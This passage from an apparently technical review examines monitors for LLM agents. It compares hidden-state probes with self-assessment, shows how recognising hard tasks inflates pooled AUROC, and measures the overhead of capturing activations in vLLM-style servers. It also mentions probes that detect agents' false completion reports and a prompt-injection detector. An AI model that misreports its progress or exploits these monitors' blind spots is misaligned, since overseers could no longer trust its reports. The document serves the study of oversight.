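The gain over text matching is also modest. The rule by Twist and colleagues triggers only after at least 2,000 characters of repetition, or roughly 500 tokens. An early warning would save about 1,800 to 2,400 tokens per loop compared with that rule. Text matching alone can already prevent much of the waste in a trace that would otherwise loop until a 32,000-token limit. Duan and colleagues do not compare their detector with a simple count of words such as "Wait" and "But", which they found to be unusually frequent just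 before a loop.

### Predicting failure from the first round

Ruan and colleagues tested probes on the harder task of predicting from an agent's first few rounds whether it would eventually fail. Their agents ran on small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They worked in TextCraft, where an agent has to craft an item by working through recipes, and WebShop, where it has to find and buy a product that fits a request.

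In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC after the first round was 0.86 with Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 with Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, its early AUROC was much lower. With Qwen3-1.7B, it was 0.59 after the first round, 0.90 after the third and above 0.92 later. With Llama-3.2-3B, it was near chance for the first two rounds.

The monitor that used only token probabilities, lengths and error counts was barely better than chance after the first round. It became informative around the third or fourth round, when over a third of the runs had already finished. Ruan and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activations predict failure before its behavior does, and they use the probe to save computation by stopping runs it predicts will fail.

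However, the comparison gives the probe an advantage unrelated to how the run is going. The hidden state at the end of the first action can reflect everything the model has read, including the task, whereas the other monitor doesn't receive the text of the task. A probe that had learned which recipes are long or which shopping requests are awkward would outperform the other monitor in the first round even if it detected nothing about the run. Ruan and colleagues trained and tested their probes on separate tasks, which keeps a probe from memorizing individual tasks but not from learning what hard tasks have in common.

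### How recognizing hard tasks raises AUROC

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi et al.) illustrates the problem with two repair tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor that never looks at a run could give every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs.

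| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Higher score goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 81 | The failed run (correct) |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 | Neither (tie) |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 | Neither (tie) |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 | The successful run (wrong) |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

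The general relationship is

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUROC

where *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In the example, *w* is 18/100 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99. This gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.90.

The share *w* shrinks as a benchmark adds tasks, because ten times as many tasks produce ten times as many same-task pairs but about a hundred times as many pairs overall. In one of the study's datasets, with 500 tasks and ten runs of each, *w* was about 0.07 percent. If a monitor's within-task AUROC on these runs rose from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect) while its cross-task AUROC stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by 0.0007 × 0.5, which is less than 0.0004.

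A predictor can get a very good pooled score just by recognizing hard tasks. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, one predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 using only how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the task. Reported scores for monitors that do read the run are often 0.85 to 0.94, according to the study.

A small *w* doesn't prove that difficulty explains a monitor's score. If every task were equally hard, cross-task pairs would be as good a test of whether the monitor detects failing runs as same-task pairs are. Ruan and colleagues ran each of 100 TextCraft tasks eight times, so *w* would be only 1 percent even if exactly half the runs of every task failed. The pooled AUROC alone can't show whether the score reflects task difficulty or detection of failing runs.

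### Early probes compared within tasks

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues also tested hidden-state probes within tasks. They took stored runs of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the same 500 software repairs and fed the recorded tokens back through the models. They trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state at four layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Only tasks with both failed and successful runs can contribute to a within-task AUROC, which left 174 tasks for Qwen and, after the team excluded very long runs, 142 for Laguna.

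The within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of layer and turn (0.551 on Qwen) was statistically distinguishable from chance. The procedure worked, since it scored 1.000 when the team gave it a feature that encoded the outcome. The hidden states did contain other information, as probes could recover a run's length and software project almost perfectly.

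On the pooled measure, a rule that used only the number of tokens so far, the logarithm of that number and the number of turns did better than the probes. On Laguna's runs, its pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at all four points. At a fixed turn, every run has the same number of turns, so the rule was in effect using only the token count, while the probe used 2,048 numbers. Within tasks, the rule scored 0.502 to 0.503, which is close to chance.

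These results rule out a strong early signal but not a weak one. The Laguna test would probably have detected a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or higher, but it could easily have missed one of 0.53.

A monitor can also pick up a run's length from the way a test is set up. Some studies evaluate monitors after 25 percent of a run, which is impossible in a live run because nobody knows the final length yet. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that reads an agent's visible actions. Its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25 percent mark but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of work. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.61. Kaddour and colleagues collected self-assessments at 25, 50 and 75 percent of a run, so their test has the same weakness, though most of their AUROCs were still close to chance.

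### One problem, 256 attempts

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found a similar pattern in single reasoning traces. Bulut started with a probe, described by Joey David in 2025, that seemed to predict from a model's first four tokens whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. David had only one trace per problem and so could not compare traces from the same problem.

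Bulut rebuilt the probe with public data in which a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to David's result. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the within-problem AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed at chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

The pooled AUROC fell too, to 0.59 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 on. A probe that detected how an attempt was going should have improved as the attempt went on. Bulut attributes the decline to information about the problem that is still present in the hidden states of the first few tokens and fades as the model writes.

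A probe trained on data pooled across problems might miss a signal within individual problems. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the hidden states of its attempts and trained a new probe on what remained. This probe scored 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. The signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems, all with few failures. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning first.

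Bulut also tested whether 15 measurements from a trace's first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty and the movement of its hidden states, improve on a prediction that uses only the question and the model's name. The measurements raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 for two small models combined, one of which was Gemma 4 E4B, the model in Khan and Khan's agent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.17, so the test can't rule out a moderate benefit.

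For Gemma alone, the prediction from the question had an AUROC of 1.0, although on only 16 test problems. A probe could therefore predict Gemma's failures very well on problems like these without detecting anything about the attempt. Khan and Khan's probe predicts a different label, but their 35 steps also come from several tasks, so part of its AUROC of 0.84 could come from recognizing the tasks on which the judge tends to report trouble.

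### When a run's own signal appears

Ruan and colleagues' probes may still detect more than difficulty. The study used smaller models and shorter tasks than EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues' probe tests. Over a third of Ruan and colleagues' runs ended within two rounds, so the first round could be a large part of the work. A software repair often takes 20 turns or more, so the agent has hardly begun after the first.

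Two patterns in EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues' data suggest that failure would be easiest to detect in small models on short tasks. First, failure becomes easier to detect as a run develops. In 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC of a predictor based on visible behavior rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Second, weaker models fail more visibly. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC tended to fall as capability rose, from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. In a separate set of runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a very large model, the AUROC stayed at chance even after 20 turns.

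The WebShop results also hint that the probe picks up something about the run itself. A shopping request is the same in round 3 as in round 1, so any signs of difficulty in its wording should have helped the probe from the start. The rise from 0.59 to 0.90 suggests that later rounds add information. Some of that information could still be about the task, for example when a search returns no suitable product. The set of runs also changes, because some end before round 3, and this could account for part of the rise.

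Ruan and colleagues have the data to test whether the probe detects failing runs or only difficult tasks, since they ran every TextCraft task eight times and every WebShop task four times. However, they report only pooled AUROCs. An estimate of difficulty can help decide which tasks deserve more computation, but a monitor that interrupts an agent has to detect whether that particular run has gone wrong.

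### Wrong answers and the steps that cause them

Even a probe that detects a real signal may catch some failures and miss others. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted wrong answers by whether the model could still have recovered. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B attempt nearly 36,000 hard mathematics problems, usually four times each. For every wrong attempt, they had the model continue from many different steps, usually 8 or 16 times per step, and measured how often it reached the right answer.

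They consider a trace lost once this success rate is at most 10 percent and never rises above that level again. Suppose the rates for one trace look like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Best rate from here on | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rate is zero after step 2 but recovers at step 3, so step 4 ruined this trace. If the best rate is at most 10 percent at step 0, before any reasoning, the problem is too hard for the model. If the best rate never falls that low, the attempt was a near miss, and the model might well succeed on another try.

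A probe trained to predict whether the final answer is correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked or retracted its work, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead is statistically reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the team had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information from the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, so the hidden states contain at least some information that the eleven features lack.

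The next table gives the share of wrong answers that the probe missed, meaning those it scored as at least 50 percent likely to be correct.

| Kind of failure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined by a single step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

A probe can miss most failures and still have an AUROC of 0.81, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. Most attempts in this data were correct, so a well-calibrated probe scores most of them above 50 percent. A stricter threshold would catch more wrong answers but also flag more correct ones.

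The differences between the rows are more concerning, because the probe was most likely to flag attempts the model could still have gotten right and much less likely to flag unrecoverable ones. This may be because the probe detects hesitation, which may be greater in a near miss than in a trace that has settled on a wrong approach.

A second probe read the same hidden states but learned from the success rates of continuations, and it reversed this order. In pairs of traces from the 8B model, one ruined by a single step and the other a near miss, the first probe rated the ruined trace as more likely to be correct 76 percent of the time, while the second did so 40 percent of the time. The probes also differed in their design, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Either way, the failures a probe catches depend heavily on how its developers train it.

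Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step that ruined a trace. This would be useful for agents because a program could restart the work from just before that step. They compared their probes with a rule that uses only the trace's length and picks a step at a fixed fraction of the way through. The rule is a strong baseline because these steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 percent of the way through for the 4B model and 75 percent for the 8B model. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the right one.

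At 4B, a probe that learned to point to the step was correct 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 46.9 percent for the length rule, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. At 8B, the only probe tested was correct 40.5 or 42.9 percent of the time, depending on its inputs, compared with 50.3 percent for the rule.

The hidden states may still contain the location in a form that these probes fail to extract. Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training schemes. The labels are also noisy, because each is based on a small number of continuations, and for about half the traces, the vector stored for the final step came from an earlier step. Even a better version of the pointing probe would not work on a live agent, because the probe needs the finished trace.

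### Settled is not the same as correct

Hidden states can also show whether an agent has settled on a course of action. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had a Llama-3.1-70B agent that could search for information answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each. These questions often require facts from several documents. For each question, they calculated the average cosine similarity between pairs of runs, using the hidden state at the end of step 4. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The measure needs several runs of the same question, so unlike a probe it can't score a single run.

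When a question's hidden states were more similar across runs, the number of steps tended to vary less (a correlation of −0.35). A monitor built on these similarities separated the fifth of questions with the most consistent step counts from the fifth with the least consistent, with an AUROC of 0.97 using all ten runs and 0.81 using three.

Similarity was a poor guide to whether the answers were right. It averaged 0.90 for questions the agent nearly always answered correctly and 0.93 for those it nearly always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. A monitor that treated settled hidden states as a sign of progress would therefore pass an agent that is consistently wrong. Ordinary probes on single runs did not predict correctness either, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. The agent answered 64 of the questions correctly in all ten runs and 23 incorrectly in all ten, so few questions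 had both correct and incorrect runs.

Much of the link between hidden-state similarity and consistency arises because runs that retrieve the same documents end up in similar internal states and then behave similarly. Overlap in retrieved text predicted consistency better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for this overlap, the hidden states added no measurable predictive power. The link was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

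They then held the earlier steps fixed and added an instruction to commit to a strategy. Compared with filler text of the same length, the instruction made the hidden states more similar and reduced the variation in the number of steps by 28 percent. It did not make the answers more accurate.

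## What each monitor costs to run

Self-assessment takes time because the model has to read the recent steps and write a report. A probe avoids both, but the program has to save the hidden states, and the developers have to train the probe first.

Khan and Khan measure overhead as a share of the total running time:

share of total = *m* / (*a* + *m*)

Self-assessment took 10.2 percent of the total time, monitor plus agent, in the first test, on a single logic puzzle, and about 11 percent in a later test with six tasks. Someone who knows how long the agent takes on its own may care more about the added time, *m*/*a*, where *m* is the monitor's time and *a* is the agent's. A monitor that takes a share *s* of the total adds *s*/(1 − *s*), so 11 percent of the total adds 0.11/0.89, or about 12.4 percent. The gap widens quickly at higher shares, and a monitor that takes half of the total time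 doubles the length of the run.

### Why writing costs more than reading

A model can process the tokens of a prompt together because the whole text is already there, but it has to write its reply one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before. For every written token, the graphics processor (GPU) has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. When a server handles few requests at once, these transfers limit its speed, as Schmitt-Ulms notes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. When the model reads a prompt, each transfer is used for hundreds of tokens.

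*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports timings that show the difference between reading and writing tokens. The tests used vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers, and chat prompts that averaged between 211 and 247 tokens. With little traffic, the server took 12 to 34 milliseconds to read a prompt and produce the first token, depending on the model. Each further token took 4.5 milliseconds with a 4-billion-parameter model and 7 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Reading therefore took roughly 0.05 to 0.16 milliseconds per token, and writing took at least about 30 times as long.

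### Counting written tokens

For short steps, it is reasonable to ignore reading at first. If the agent writes *n* tokens per step, the program checks every *k* steps and the status report has *r* tokens, then

share of total = *r* / (*kn* + *r*)

Khan and Khan set *k* to 2 and cap *r* at 80. If every reply reached that cap, steps of about 324 tokens would produce their 11 percent, because 80/(2 × 324 + 80) = 0.11. But they don't report how long their agent's steps were, and the replies may have been shorter. Replies of 50 tokens and steps of about 200 would give the same share.

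| Tokens per step | Steps between checks | Tokens per reply | Share of total | Added to agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 324 | 1 | 80 | 20% | 25% |
| 324 | 2 | 80 | 11% | 12% |
| 324 | 10 | 80 | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 80 | 4% | 4% |
| 324 | 2 | 1,000 | 61% | 154% |

The 11 percent overhead therefore depends on the settings, and the same checks would add proportionally much less overhead to an agent with longer steps. If the developer raises the cap so that the model can reason before it answers, checking takes longer than the agent's own work (last row).

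### Long tool outputs and cached context

Khan and Khan's tasks were philosophical puzzles and design questions done without tools, so their measurements don't include reading tool outputs, which can be the larger part of a check for a coding agent.

Suppose the model takes 5 milliseconds to write a token and 0.1 milliseconds to read one. The agent again writes 324 tokens per step, and each step also returns 5,000 tokens of tool output, such as the log of a test run. Over two steps, the agent spends 3.24 seconds writing and 1 second reading the new output. The status prompt contains three steps, or about 16,000 tokens, which take 1.6 seconds to read. The reply takes another 0.4 seconds, so the check takes 2 seconds, or 32 percent of the combined time for the agent's two steps and the check. Without tool outputs, the check would take 13 percent.

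The agent processes each tool output only once because the server stores the intermediate results for each token, which later tokens use, in a KV cache. The server can reuse these results only when the preceding text is exactly the same. A three-step window starts in the middle of the agent's record, so the earlier text is missing and the model has to process the window from the beginning.

The program can avoid most of this processing by adding the status question to the end of the agent's full record. The server then reuses the cached record and reads only the question. Reading a 50-token question takes 5 milliseconds, and the check falls to about 9 percent of the total. The model also sees the original task and the early steps. The saving disappears if the server has already cleared the cache to make room for other requests. Generating the answer also becomes somewhat slower with a long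 record because each new token has to draw on all of it.

The program can also shorten the tool outputs. If it keeps 500 tokens of each, the check takes about 13 percent of the total, but this may cut the line showing that the same error has come back.

Time spent waiting for tools can make a monitor seem to use less computation than it does. If each tool takes 10 seconds to run, the two-second check is only 8 percent of the total time, but it uses as much computation as before. The program could even run the check while it waits for a tool, so that the check adds no delay. Token counts are a better measure for a developer who pays for computation.

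### Whether a probe is free

Khan and Khan report "zero measured inference overhead" for their probe, which is right as far as the arithmetic goes. Averaging ten vectors of 2,560 numbers and applying the weights takes about 31,000 additions and multiplications. Generating one token with a model that uses about 4.5 billion parameters takes roughly 9 billion operations, at two per parameter, or about 300,000 times as many.

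Saving the vectors is the more expensive part. Khan and Khan use a setting in the Hugging Face software that returns the hidden states of every layer. Counting the initial vectors at layer 0, that is 43 vectors per token. At 16-bit precision each number takes two bytes, so the states take

43 × 2,560 × 2 = 220,160 bytes,

or about 220 kB per token. A step of 324 tokens produces 71 MB, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces 2.2 GB if the program keeps its states too. The probe needs only one layer of the last ten tokens, which is 10 × 2,560 × 2 bytes, or about 51 kB in total.

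The overhead formula could also miss any slowdown from saving the hidden states. It counts the time that the monitor's own operations take, but the model saves the states while it generates the agent's response. Any slowdown would therefore be included in the agent's time, *a*, and the monitor's share would stay at zero. A fair test would compare the agent's speed with and without saving, but Khan and Khan don't report one.

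Saving the hidden states may still have added little overhead in their case. The model computes them anyway, and for a single agent with short steps, keeping them on the GPU uses memory but adds little time. This approach fails with many requests at once. When Yu, Xiong and colleagues used the built-in Hugging Face setting on batches of 64 requests, the GPU ran out of memory. Moving the states to main memory after every token avoided this but slowed generation by 20 to 42.5 percent.

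### Capturing hidden states on a server

Serving programs such as vLLM are fast partly because of an optimization that makes the model harder to inspect as it runs. Generating a token takes many short GPU operations, and *Foundry* (2026) explains that starting them one at a time from the CPU can take up much of the total time. The program therefore records the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it with a single command. A monitoring tool that inserts ordinary Python code between two layers breaks this recording.

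Working with a model's hidden states can slow it severely. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) tested two popular research tools by using them to change the hidden states of one layer. The average time per token rose by 154 percent with NNsight and 443 percent with TransformerLens. The paper's own system, which builds the extra operations into the CUDA graph, added 1.2 percent.

*CoRun* (2026) notes that serving programs commonly use CUDA graphs only for generating the response, because prompts vary too much in length. A probe that reads the last token of the prompt, like the one by Xu and colleagues, could therefore be easier to add than one that reads the response.

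#### vLLM's own feature

Since version 0.18, vLLM has been able to save hidden states itself. The feature builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass them on. The feature adds a dummy draft model that only stores the states it receives, and a second component then writes them to a file.

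These files can be large. In Schmitt-Ulms's example, four layers of Qwen3-8B over 8,000 tokens take 268 MB. At launch, the feature saved only the states of prompt tokens, and the server had to wait for each write to finish. To probe a response, a program would have had to send it back as part of a new prompt, and the model would have had to process it again.

According to vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, a request can now include the hidden states of generated tokens, and separate threads now write the files in the background. The documentation recommends storing the files in main memory instead of on a disk. Users must also disable chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces so that the server can keep generating other replies in between. Without chunked prefill, one agent's long tool output can delay everyone else's requests.

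The dummy model's stored states also take memory from the KV cache, according to the page for IBM's *vLLM.hook*, a competing tool. In addition, the dummy model occupies the setting that would otherwise select a real draft model for speculative decoding, which can make text generation two to five times as fast. A server that had been using speculative decoding could therefore lose far more time than it spends saving states.

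Ruan and colleagues suggest using this feature to run their failure probes on live agents. In their experiments, they obtained the hidden states by running finished transcripts through the model again. They acknowledge that extracting the states live would add overhead, and they report savings in generated tokens but did not measure time or money.

#### Measured slowdowns

Yu, Xiong and colleagues introduce DMI, a tool that copies hidden states into a separate area of GPU memory and moves them to main memory in the background. Its developers compared it with vLLM's feature for extracting hidden states in ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. IBM's tool, usually called vLLM Hook, lets users choose which internal data to capture. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) timed it on detecting prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions meant for the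 model.

| Method | Data captured | Slowdown | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own feature | All layers, prompt only | Reads 20–42% fewer tokens per second | DMI's developers |
| DMI | All layers and other data, prompt only | Reads 2–14% fewer tokens per second | DMI's developers |
| DMI | All layers, live requests | About 6% on average | DMI's developers |
| vLLM Hook, early version | All layers, live requests | 5–8 times as long per written token | DMI's developers |
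| vLLM Hook, early version | Selected attention data | 1% longer | vLLM Hook's developers |
| OrigaMI | Varies, average of nine uses | 1.84% fewer tokens per second | OrigaMI's developers |

Every figure comes from a team that developed one of the tools, and each team's tool does well in its own tests. The two seemingly contradictory results for vLLM Hook come from very different jobs. In DMI's test, the tool copied the hidden states of every layer to main memory and made the model wait for each copy. In IBM's test, it needed only the attention data that the injection detector uses. The first two rows exclude the time for writing to storage and cover all 37 positions at which vLLM can save states in the tested model, according to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*. A probe that reads one layer would need far less.

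OrigaMI's test of a single-layer probe is the closest match to a probe like Khan and Khan's, and it had one of the lowest overheads of the nine uses. An overhead of 1 or 2 percent therefore seems realistic on a server with suitable software, which is more than zero but much less than 11 percent.

In IBM's test, Ko and Chen also compared the two kinds of monitor. A request took 1.060 seconds without detection. Using the model's internal data increased that by 1 percent, to 1.072 seconds, and asking the same model in an extra call increased it by 9 percent, to 1.153 seconds. The test covered only one detection task and one 8-billion-parameter model, but the gap is similar to the one expected between a status report and a probe.

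Capturing hidden states may soon become routine. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 version that keeps CUDA graphs by default. The paper reports "only a small decoding overhead" but gives no figure. Users can choose which layers and token positions to save, and one included example is a probe that scores an agent's step before the agent acts.

### A probe score against a judge call

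Xu and colleagues built the MCAIR probe to detect false completion reports and timed it against language-model judges. One probe score took 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds, including the steps that combine and compress the hidden states, while a judge call took about 1 to 3 seconds. Taken at face value, these timings make the probe thousands of times faster.

That comparison leaves out the time needed to capture the hidden states, because timing started only after they had reached the main processor. If capture slowed the model by 2 percent, it would add about 32 milliseconds to a step that takes 1.6 seconds to write, which is around 200 times as long as computing the score takes. The probe would still be 30 to 100 times faster than a judge call. The team called the judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, over the internet, so their times also depend partly on the network and on how busy the services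 were.

The amount of text affected the judges' costs unevenly:

| Judge | Text it read | Tokens per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Final answer | 1,160 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full run | 4,960 | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Final answer | 1,160 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Full run | 5,540 | 3.11 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the call used more than four times as many tokens but took only 46 percent longer, which is consistent with most of the extra tokens being input. For a developer who pays per token, the cost would rise by more than 46 percent. These figures are for one verdict per run. If a monitor sent the growing record to a judge every two steps, the developer would pay for much of the same text each time.

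A monitor can also change how long the agent runs. When Xu and colleagues used the probe to trigger reviews of the agent's own work, the average run with Qwen3-8B fell from 377 to 276 seconds and from 98,400 to 65,900 tokens, even though the reviews took time. With Gemma3-12B, it fell from 129 to 106 seconds. None of these tasks could be completed as requested, and the agents saved time by reporting failure sooner. On tasks that an agent can complete, a false alarm would add work.

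Self-assessment adds 12.4 percent to the agent's running time, so it saves time overall only if it prevents more than 12 wasted steps in every 100. A probe that adds 2 percent has to prevent about two.

### When the one-off costs pay off

A status prompt is ready as soon as someone has written and tested it. A probe first needs labeled steps and training. The training itself takes little time for a logistic regression, so labeling makes up most of the cost. If *F* is this one-off cost, and *cₛ* and *cₚ* are the costs per run of self-assessment and the probe, the probe becomes cheaper after

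*N* = *F* / (*cₛ* − *cₚ*)

runs. Suppose that a run has 50 steps of 324 tokens, at 5 milliseconds per token. The agent takes 81 seconds. Twenty-five status reports of 80 tokens add 10 seconds, and a probe with a 2 percent overhead adds 1.6. The probe saves about 8.4 seconds per run.

Khan and Khan recommend that future work use at least 200 examples each of degraded and healthy steps. In the data used for their best probe, 10 of 35 steps were degraded, so collecting 200 degraded examples would require about 700 steps. If the agent has to run just to produce these steps and its own model labels them, each step requires generating 404 tokens, which takes about 2 seconds. The total is 24 minutes of GPU time, which the probe would save over about 170 runs. In a second round of data collection, only 3 of 32 steps were degraded. At that rate, the developers would need about 2,100 steps, and the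 probe would take about 510 runs to save the GPU time spent on them.

The probe needs far more runs to recover its cost if people have to label the data. The labelers for Xu and colleagues checked only final reports, but there were 1,779 of them. At an assumed two minutes per report and $30 per hour, labeling them would cost about $1,800. If a GPU costs $3 per hour, the 8.4 seconds the probe saves per run are worth 0.7 cents, so it would need about 250,000 runs to recover the labeling cost.

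The count of runs starts again whenever an update to the model makes the probe unreliable. A team with 3,000 runs between updates would recover the cost of model-made labels each time, but not the cost of new human labels. The team may be able to reuse its old labels, because a label such as "this step repeats an earlier one" describes the text, which the update doesn't change. It can run the stored steps through the updated model, save the new hidden states and retrain the probe. Reading 700 steps of 324 tokens each takes about 23 seconds, plus the time to read the prompts, and the probe would save that much time within a few runs.

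Reusing stored steps works less well if the updated model makes different mistakes from the old one, because the steps no longer represent its behavior. Ruan and colleagues advise refreshing both the probe and its alarm thresholds on labeled data when the agent's tasks or circumstances change. An update can also affect self-assessment, since the new model may answer the same status prompt differently. Developers need some labeled steps to check either monitor after an update, but retraining the probe usually takes many more.

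## The experiment that ran both monitors on the same agent

That a probe needs less compute to run matters only if it helps the agent at least as much as self-assessment does. Khan and Khan tested this in three batches of runs.

| Batch | Model | Conditions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gemma 4 E4B | No monitor, self-assessment | One paradox, in two sessions |
| Second | Gemma 4 E4B | No monitor, self-assessment, probe | Six tasks, three runs per condition |
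| Third | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B | No monitor, self-assessment | Three tasks |

Both monitors ran only in the second batch, which had 54 runs of six steps each, on three types of task. Khan and Khan expected the agent to loop on the Liar Paradox ("This sentence is false") and the Ship of Theseus (is a ship still the same ship once every plank is new?). They expected it to drift on an open question about consciousness and on designing a startup. The last two tasks, choosing a database and designing an algorithm, are "structured", meaning they end in a clear deliverable.

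### What the study measured

The study has two outcome measures, quality and repetition. Gemma itself scored the quality of each step from 0 to 10 on relevance, progress and coherence. Khan and Khan measured repetition between consecutive steps with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both steps divided by the number that appear in either.

"The sentence is true" and "The sentence is false" contradict each other, but their similarity is 0.6 because they share three of their five distinct words. "The sentence is false" has a similarity of 0 with "This statement cannot be true", which makes the same claim in entirely different words. Khan and Khan acknowledge that the measure misses repetition in different words. It also misses loops longer than one step. The agent that alternates between running its date test and opening the file would score low, because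 each step differs from the one before.

### The 52 to 62 percent fall in repetition

The first batch used only the Liar Paradox. In the results that Khan and Khan print in full, the self-assessment monitor intervened once, after step 2. With the monitor, average similarity was 52 percent lower (0.176 versus 0.367), and the average quality score was 9.3 rather than 8.8. The abstract reports a fall in similarity of 52 to 62 percent on "loop-prone tasks", but that range comes from two sessions of this one task.

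The effect did not appear in the larger batch. Across the six tasks, self-assessment had an average effect on repetition of +0.014, and the probe had an average effect of −0.646. Positive numbers mean more repetition, and effects smaller than 0.2 in either direction count as negligible. Khan and Khan don't give the repetition results for each task, so self-assessment may still have helped on the Liar Paradox. But the agent ran at temperature 1.0, where two runs of the same task can differ a lot by chance, so two sessions are too few to tell whether it did.

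### Effect sizes from three runs

The results of the second batch are in Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of effect size:

*d* = (average with monitor − average without) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of runs within a condition. Khan and Khan call an effect above 0.8 large. The table gives the effects on quality.

| Task | Type | Self-assessment | Probe | Probe's lead |
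|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar Paradox | Loop-prone | +0.71 | +2.04 | +1.33 |
| Ship of Theseus | Loop-prone | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | Drift-prone | +0.43 | +0.87 | +0.44 |
| Startup design | Drift-prone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Database choice | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 | +0.82 |
| Algorithm design | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 | −0.04 |
| Mean | | +0.047 | +0.471 | +0.42 |

The value −0.82 appears three times, probably because in each case five of the six runs tied and one differed. With three runs per condition, that pattern always gives a *d* of 0.82 in one direction or the other, because the odd run increases the difference in averages and the spread in the same proportion. For example, suppose the three runs without a monitor all score 9.0, and the three runs with one score 9.0, 9.0 and 8.9. The averages differ by 0.033, the pooled standard deviation is 0.041, and *d*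 is −0.82. If the last run had scored 3.0 instead of 8.9, *d* would still be −0.82.

So the "large" harm on the database task may come from a tenth of a point in one run. On the Ship of Theseus, both monitors would get an effect size of −0.82 if one unmonitored run scored slightly higher than the other eight and those eight tied. This is an inference, because Khan and Khan don't print the scores of individual runs. Ties are plausible, though, because three other entries in the table are exactly zero, and in the first batch Gemma gave its own unmonitored work 8.8 out of 10, which leaves little room for improvement.

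The only very large effect, +2.04 for the probe on the Liar Paradox, is also uncertain. With three runs on each side, it corresponds to a *t* of 2.5 and a *p*-value of about 0.07, so a monitor with no effect would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. The table has twelve entries, so one such result would not be surprising. Cohen's *d* also overstates the true effect by about a quarter on average in samples this small, and correcting for that would lower the probe's mean from +0.47 to about +0.38.

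### Whether the probe beat self-assessment

A paired *t*-test compares the two monitors task by task. It divides the average lead by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the six leads divided by the square root of six:

*t* = 0.425 / (0.557 / √6) ≈ 1.9

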